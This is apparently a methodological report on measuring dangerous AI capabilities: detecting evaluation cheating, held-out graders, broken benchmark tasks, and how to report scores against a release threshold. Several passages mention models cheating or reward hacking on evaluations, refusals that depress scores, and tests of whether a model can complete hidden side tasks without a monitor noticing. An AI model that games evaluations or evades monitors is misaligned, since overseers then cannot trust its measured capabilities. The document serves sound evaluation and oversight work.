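1. Write a list of known cheats for each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. Give three reviewer models the list, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Have each reviewer rate its confidence from 1 to 10 that the run contains cheating.
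4. Average the ratings, and flag runs that score 5 or more.

People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can remove false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss. Showing the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable.

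If an evaluator reviews only the highest-scoring configuration, its corrected score may fall below that of an unchecked one. The evaluator should then check that configuration too, and continue until the one with the highest score has been checked. Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration of Opus 4.6, whose score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The evaluator should also rerun the top-scoring configuration after removing the fault, because the model can cheat again under the same conditions. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. However, restrictions that are too strict can push the score below what a real attacker could achieve. One of CAISI's old prompts banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download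 the source code and inspect it.

A *held-out grader* is one that played no part in the search. If two graders each pass 1% of failed attempts, and their errors are independent, both will pass about one failed attempt in 10,000. The chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts then falls from 39% to 0.5%. But if the second grader passes 30% of the failures that the first one passes, the chance is still 14%. Two language models with similar prompts may share many errors, so a human expert or a direct test of the result is a better second grader. As with held-out tasks, the engineer must not see the held-out grader's results during the search.

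The evaluator can also correct an average score if she knows the error rates. If the grader wrongly fails a share g of real successes,

true success rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − g)

The method in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) likewise starts by measuring a grader's errors, then sets how heavily to rely on it.

### Failures that the model didn't cause

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, warned that software tests can reject correct answers as well as pass wrong ones. Evaluators often check for only one of these errors. For example, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires transcripts for all passing runs and scores reward hacking as zero. This check can only lower a score, because it doesn't look for correct answers that the tests rejected.

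Suppose a configuration passes 42 of 100 attempts, and reviewers reject five of the passes, which lowers the score to 37%. If they had also read the failures and found eight that a broken task or tool had ruined, the score on the remaining 92 attempts would be 40%. Someone trying to rule out a danger should worry more about the ruined attempts than the rejected passes, because counting ruined attempts as failures understates the model's capability.

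Broken tasks can be common even in a carefully reviewed suite. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In more than half of those, the instructions and the grader disagreed. One grader required the model to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. Other tasks allowed too little memory or time, or had broken because outside software or websites had changed.

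Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and tested 19 agents on both versions. According to their fitted line, an agent that scored 50% on the original tasks would score about 54% on the repaired ones. The conference version of *Benchmarks as Software* reports a largest gain of 12 points. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents didn't benefit. The defects had therefore hidden ability mainly in stronger agents, which are the most important to measure in a dangerous-capability test.

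Faults can also arise from how the model and the scaffold work together. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on its hacking tasks and found that one model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly because it entered refusals into the tool for submitting answers. If a model scored 20% overall but did not engage in 30% of its attempts, its score on the remaining attempts would be about 29%. The refusals would count as spurious failures under METR's 2024 guidelines.

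A quick first check is to run a known correct solution through every task and see whether the grader passes it. This finds broken software and missing resources, but not graders that reject other valid solutions. To look for those, an evaluator can read a random sample of failed runs. If she reads 30 and finds none caused by the task or the tools, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such failures is still 9.5%.

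## What to report for which decision, with a worked case

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety reports on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's card covers GPT-6 Astra. Both reports give detailed results, but neither company states how many prompts and scaffolds it tried to get its dangerous-capability scores.

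| Information in the capability assessment | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations tried | Conditions for some tests, but no total | "A variety" of methods, but no total |
| Tasks used to choose them | None given | None given |
| Confidence intervals | For some biology tests and an overall capability index | For some safeguard and monitoring tests, but not for the biology scores in the text |
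| Compute | Tokens, hours and attempts for biological design; two time limits on a hacking test | Success plotted against tokens on a hacking test; time limits on some AI research tests |
| Points added for later elicitation | None | None |

Anthropic is more explicit about compute. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model had eight attempts, each with a GPU, a million tokens and two hours of tool use. One attempt predicted the sequences' performance better than the best of 57 human participants. But Anthropic's highest benchmark requires the average attempt to beat the best human, and the average only passed the 90th percentile. Anthropic also reports that one outside team used about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to break Fable's safeguards, but it gives no such figures for its own elicitation.

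OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are hard to compare even on the same test. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, with 16 steps for each flaw. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, which gives Astra 100%. Anthropic pools three and also reports an average of 11.8 steps per attempt, or 12.6 when the software prompted the model to continue after it stopped early. On a virology test, OpenAI's threshold is 31%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Anthropic's is 22.1%, the average expert's score.

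The labels can also confuse readers. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", but describes the scores that count refusals as successes as "a conservative upper bound". Both can be right, because counting refusals as successes accounts for refusals but not for better scaffolds.

The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and safeguards against leaks between development and test data. Its researchers share both positive and negative results with each other, which gives the institute part of a search log. When the institute tested Astra for abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, it estimated the length of maths problem Astra can solve without written reasoning and gave an interval for that estimate. It warned that leaked questions might have inflated the estimate and that testing time was short. It also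 stated that it had not tested whether Astra actually evades monitors and had not completed its tests with agents.

Google DeepMind publishes separate safety reports for major models, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its capability levels also include a margin. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's rules, the latest version of those rules adds "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

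Outsiders can judge how close a model came to a threshold only if the company states the threshold as a number. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card for the next version, released in November. The model's biology results had improved, but Anthropic decided that it was still below the more serious of the company's two biological risk levels. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it.

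### A hundred tasks and a threshold of 50%

Suppose a company will release a model without extra safeguards only if it can show that the model solves fewer than 50% of a certain kind of task, such as breaking into small office networks. The evaluator has 100 independent tasks, and she randomly assigns 40 to the search and holds out the other 60.

She tries 40 configurations on the 40 search tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run. Their scores average 32% with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the best configuration solves 20 tasks, or 50%. She freezes the five highest-scoring configurations and runs each once on the 60 held-out tasks. The best of the five solves 22, or 37%, and the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for that score is about 48%. It solves 14 tasks within 2.5 million tokens, 18 within 5 million and 22 within 10 million, so its score is still rising when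 it reaches the token limit.

People who think reported maxima are too high would give the 50% little weight, because forty equally good configurations with a true score of 34% and independent errors would also produce a top score of about 50% on 40 tasks. The actual scores vary somewhat more than luck would explain, and shrinking the top score towards the average gives an estimate of 38%. The held-out score of 37% is close to that, though it may be a few points too high because it is the best of five. People with this view would conclude that the model is well below the threshold.

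People who consider an overestimate the safer error might restrict the model because its top search score reached 50%. If they wanted a guarantee with fewer false alarms, they would use the 48% limit and narrowly clear the model. With 23 successes the limit would still be slightly below 50%, and with 24 it would be 51%. If a software fault had ruined two of the failed runs and the evaluator counted them as successes, as METR's 2024 guidelines allow, the model would not pass.

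Those who regard the maximum as a floor would not clear the model, because each of the last two doublings of the token budget added four solved tasks. If that trend continues, the configuration will solve 26 tasks at 20 million tokens, with an upper limit of 55%, and 30 tasks, or exactly 50%, at 40 million.

Forecasting from the spread of scores first requires removing the part due to luck, which leaves a standard deviation of about 5 points in the true scores. If true scores follow a bell curve, the best of 5,000 configurations from the same pool would have a true score of about 51%. Lowering or raising the observed variance by one standard error moves this forecast to 43% or 57%, so the forecast can't settle the question.

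On the remaining view, the data don't bound anything until the company names an adversary. The five configurations may reasonably represent an amateur who uses published scaffolds and at most 10 million tokens per target, but the evaluator has no data on someone who can fine-tune the model.

In this case, the evaluator should probably base the decision on the token curve. Testing on held-out tasks has removed the effect of luck in the search, and the limit is so close to the threshold that doubling the token budget once more could push it over. The evaluator should rerun the five configurations with 40 million tokens before clearing the model.

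### The 35 dropped configurations and the untried ones

The 48% limit covers the best of the five frozen configurations, whichever one that is, and needs no correction for the number of configurations. A Bonferroni correction would raise the limit to about 53% and reverse the decision.

The other 35 configurations never ran on the held-out tasks, so the evaluator has only their search scores. Suppose all five frozen configurations solved at least 17 of the 40 search tasks, and the best dropped one solved 16. The upper limit for 16 of 40 tasks is 54%, even if she had listed all forty configurations in advance. A configuration with a true score of 50% solves 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so she may have dropped one that reaches the threshold.

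She could cover all forty by freezing them and running each on the 60 held-out tasks. This would take 2,400 runs instead of 300, and it could raise the largest limit but not lower it.

Running more tasks wouldn't make the limit apply to untried configurations, such as one with a debugger if none of the forty had one.

However, more held-out tasks would reduce false alarms. If a single configuration has a true score of 37%, its upper limit falls below 50% only 64% of the time with 60 tasks, but about 90% of the time with 130.

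### Matching the number to the decision

| Decision | Number to use | Cost if the estimate is too low | Cost if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a threshold | Largest upper limit among the frozen configurations, at the adversary's token budget | The company releases a dangerous model without enough safeguards | Legitimate users lose access, and the company pays for safeguards it didn't need |
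| Comparing models or tracking a trend | Difference on the same fresh tasks after equal searches | A real increase in capability goes unnoticed | People respond to progress that didn't happen |
| Choosing a safeguard | Upper limit on the share of new attacks that get through | Attackers get past the safeguard | The company rejects a good safeguard or blocks more harmless requests than it needs to |
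| Forecasting misuse after release | Score extended to the adversary's budget, plus a margin | Harm occurs, and the company can't recall published weights | The company withholds a model that would have been safe |

A company should choose its confidence level before seeing the results, based on how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm. If it considers a missed danger far worse, it should choose 99% rather than 95%. In the worked case, this raises the upper limit to about 53%, and the model fails.

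Comparing models requires equal elicitation effort on each. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. For this test, Anthropic gave the older Claude Mythos Preview a prompt search equivalent to the one for Mythos 5.1, and the older model's success rate reached 15%. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its written reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. However, Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor, so the comparison shows how each model did against the oversight of its time, not which is more capable.

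In the worked case, suppose the evaluator also runs last year's model, with last year's best configuration, on the 60 held-out tasks. The old model solves 15 and the new model solves 22. Only the new model solves 11 of the tasks, and only the old one solves four. The exact one-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of 5.9%, so the data don't quite establish an increase. They don't rule one out either, because the 95% upper limit on the gain is about 22 percentage points. Someone worried about rising capability should report that limit and not just "no significant difference".

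An average over many tests suits longer trends because it is less sensitive to one lucky maximum. Anthropic combines benchmark results into an index, on which Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scores 159.5, which is inside that interval. Anthropic calculated the intervals by repeatedly refitting the index to a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore reflect how much the choice of benchmarks matters, but not how much either model's scores would have risen with better elicitation.

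A company choosing a safeguard should test it against new attacks. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker model that had not generated any of the training data, so those prompts serve much the same purpose as held-out tasks. In a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all of n attacks, for increasing n. This is more informative than a single average when attackers can keep trying. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time if the attacks were independent.

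A forecast of misuse should assume the adversary's budget rather than the evaluator's. At the prices in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, an amateur could easily afford the 40 million tokens that might be enough to reach 50% in the worked case. If the company plans to publish the weights, the forecast also has to allow for fine-tuning and techniques developed later.

### A short reporting list

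An evaluator could report the worked case in five items:

1. *The search log.* This is a record of all 40 configurations, including the 35 dropped ones, with their scores, token budgets and the order in which she tried them. It should also state which tasks she read while revising them. The log is data, and it lets others estimate the luck and see what the search left out.
2. *The held-out score.* The best of five frozen configurations solved 22 of 60 fresh tasks, or 37%. This is also data, but it depends on the grader, so the evaluator should state how many passes and failures she checked by hand and what she changed.
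3. *The upper limit.* With 95% confidence, the highest true score among the five is at most 48% at 10 million tokens. The guarantee rests on proof if the tasks are independent random draws and she froze the configurations before running them. Whether the tasks resemble an attacker's real targets is a matter of judgement.
4. *The compute curve.* The winning configuration solved 14, 18 and 22 tasks within 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens. These points are data, but extending the curve to 40 million tokens relies on the assumption that it keeps rising at the same rate.
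5. *The assumed adversary and the margin.* The evaluator might assume an amateur with published scaffolds, 40 million tokens per target and no ability to fine-tune. Two more doublings at the same rate would add 13 points, which would raise the 48% limit to about 61%, above the threshold. Past gains can inform this margin, but choosing the adversary and the margin takes judgement. The evaluator should therefore report the margin separately from the 48%, so that a reader who expects a weaker or stronger adversary can replace it.
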